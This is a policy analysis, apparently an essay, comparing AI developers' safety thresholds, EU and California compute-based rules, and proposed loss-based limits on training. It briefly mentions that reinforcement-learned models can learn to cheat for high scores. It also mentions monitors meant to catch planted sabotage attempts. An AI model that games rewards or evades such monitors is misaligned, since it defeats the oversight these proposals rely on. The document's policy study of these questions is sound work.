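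Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply, as the one for automated research shows. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The company also counts it as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's October estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was about twofold, right at the threshold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. That estimate also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's rule. Under the rule, Anthropic must compare the new pace with its fastest sustained progress over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

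OpenAI changed its rules after pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The company now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills (*AI employees sound alarm*, 2026) that the new requirements could slow releases.

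Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines "critical capability levels", with early-warning tests for each. It requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this review before large-scale use inside the company.

| Developer | Check on use inside the company | Check on public release |
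|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI | Review before staff use | Further review |
| Google DeepMind | Review before large-scale use, for advanced AI research ability | Review if the model has reached a critical level |

The timing of a review matters because a model can do damage before release. It can take harmful actions during tests, someone can steal it, and employees can use it to train its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's review comes early enough to prevent harm from internal use. Anthropic's analysis may come weeks after internal use begins, but the public can read it and check the reasoning.

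A safety case is also more flexible than a fixed test because it can combine evidence of what a model can't do with evidence that monitoring would catch an attempt. But somebody has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own case. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to assess the risk. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic.

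### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign it choose when to run lighter tests during development, such as after a set amount of time or computation, or when more people get access. They define unacceptable levels of risk in advance, with a safety margin, and fully assess the model before release. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

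California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or a level at which a developer has to stop, so a company could set a lax threshold, publish it and still comply.

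Both laws use training computation to decide which models to cover. This helps because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the same amount of computation produces more capability every year. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms as an illustration. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. The computation needed would fall below California's threshold almost at once and nearly reach the EU's within two years.

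According to Faisal's report on Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. If those figures include reinforcement learning, most of these models fall below the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model, despite being among the strongest in the world. The law would still cover Anthropic if it had trained any model above that threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more developers whose models are far behind. They could also add a criterion based on test scores, which would cover efficient models but require someone to test them first.

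Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computation used to run a model. A developer can improve results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies, and neither adds to the training total. A training-compute threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter for deciding which companies have to report, but a poor indicator of when a model becomes dangerous.

### A common limit based on loss

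Pachocki proposed limits that would take better algorithms into account. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would pair each limit with a milestone in understanding or monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. No developer would pass a limit until researchers had reached its milestone. The developers would then agree on the next limit.

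A limit on loss restrains the growth of general ability, so evaluators don't have to foresee which dangerous ability comes next, as they do when they set a threshold for a specific danger such as hacking. It is also harder to get around through more efficient training than a limit on compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks loss is a better basis for limits than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Cotra also supports tracking loss and setting limits around it.

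Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit. If it were set where he expects the next major advances, OpenAI could reach it within a few months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026. That would leave little time to negotiate a milestone, let alone meet it.

Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan objects that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales can't be compared. Loss also doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining alone would encourage more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, and models can learn to get them by cheating.

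The objection about scales is the easiest to deal with. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was simple to correct. They are right about the tokens, but the companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. An outside body could keep that text secret and run every company's base models on it.

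Cheating by the companies is harder to prevent. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while hardly hurting the abilities it cares about. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a developer adds a step that takes 5 percent of the probability from the model's predictions and spreads it evenly over all possible tokens. The probability of a typical correct token falls to 95 percent of its former value, which adds −ln(0.95), or 0.051, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then measure 0.731, about the same as OpenAI's unreleased model from November. The developer could remove the extra step afterwards. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice such a crude change but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim agrees that the measure is easy to sabotage deliberately but thinks most alternatives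 are easier to game.

How much would a limit slow progress if every company obeyed it? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula of the form

index score = constant − a × loss + b × release date in years

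The coefficient b, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so 52 percent of the progress would have continued with loss held constant (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Improvements that now take a year would take about 1.9 years (1.3 to 2.9 across the interval).

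The estimate is similar whether one measures loss on code or on web text, so loss on code is less likely to be a special case. But Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's history suggests a smaller effect, because a cap at GPT-4o's loss would hardly have slowed the company's progress from that model to o3. Companies that hit a cap would also move people and computing power into reinforcement learning, which could raise b. On the other hand, reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns without better base models, and then a cap would slow progress by more than half.

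The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's own proposal includes outside evaluators who work inside the companies. They could test models after reinforcement learning, when much of the gain has already happened, and check whether a company was manipulating its loss. Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative measure. The two proposals are compatible, since a limit could apply as soon as either a model's loss or its scores in outside tests passed an agreed level. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for this.

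Stein-Perlman has a different objection, which applies to any limit on finished models. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, so the first model released after it ended could be much more capable. A badly designed limit could therefore cause the kind of capability jump it is meant to prevent. gw suggests that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining in 2026, which would be the same effect without a limit. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available for AI research, or require a delay before companies use new models.

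### Whether companies would keep to voluntary limits

Companies sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, but its leaders wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Voluntary rules can also change much faster than laws, which is useful when the measurements are new and probably need correcting.

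Companies can also weaken their safety commitments. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of what it calls a voluntary framework, without that unconditional promise. The company explains that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

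A pause by a careful company makes the world less safe only if it makes other companies more dangerous. Suppose the careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and two careless ones each have a 2 percent chance. The combined risk is 4.9 percent, and it falls to 4.0 percent if the careful company stops and the others stay the same. The others could become more dangerous if, for example, they gain the careful company's customers or useful safety research stops. The argument against pausing needs evidence that this would happen, and the answer probably depends on how long the pause lasts.

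Anthropic has kept some conditional commitments. If it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It also aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Neither commitment covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where restraint would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and the danger may be greatest.

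In a September 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defenses against other AI systems, but warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Anthropic's decision to give software defenders first access to Mythos Preview suggests that this argument has some force. But any company can make the same argument for any model, so it can't determine where a limit should be.

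In the same essay, Pachocki says he wants safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. That would address Anthropic's worry about careless competitors, at least in the countries that took part. It would also mean that employees didn't have to trust their managers. Some of the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's November essays don't name an outside body to do the checking.

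Enforcement would require a clear rule for when development may continue. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can currently get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause. A milestone such as "a successor to monitors that read written reasoning" is too vague for an auditor to check. A more useful milestone might require a monitor to catch all of 300 sabotage attempts planted by testers, which would put its failure rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The testers would also have to hide the attempts as well as the next model could, before that model existed.
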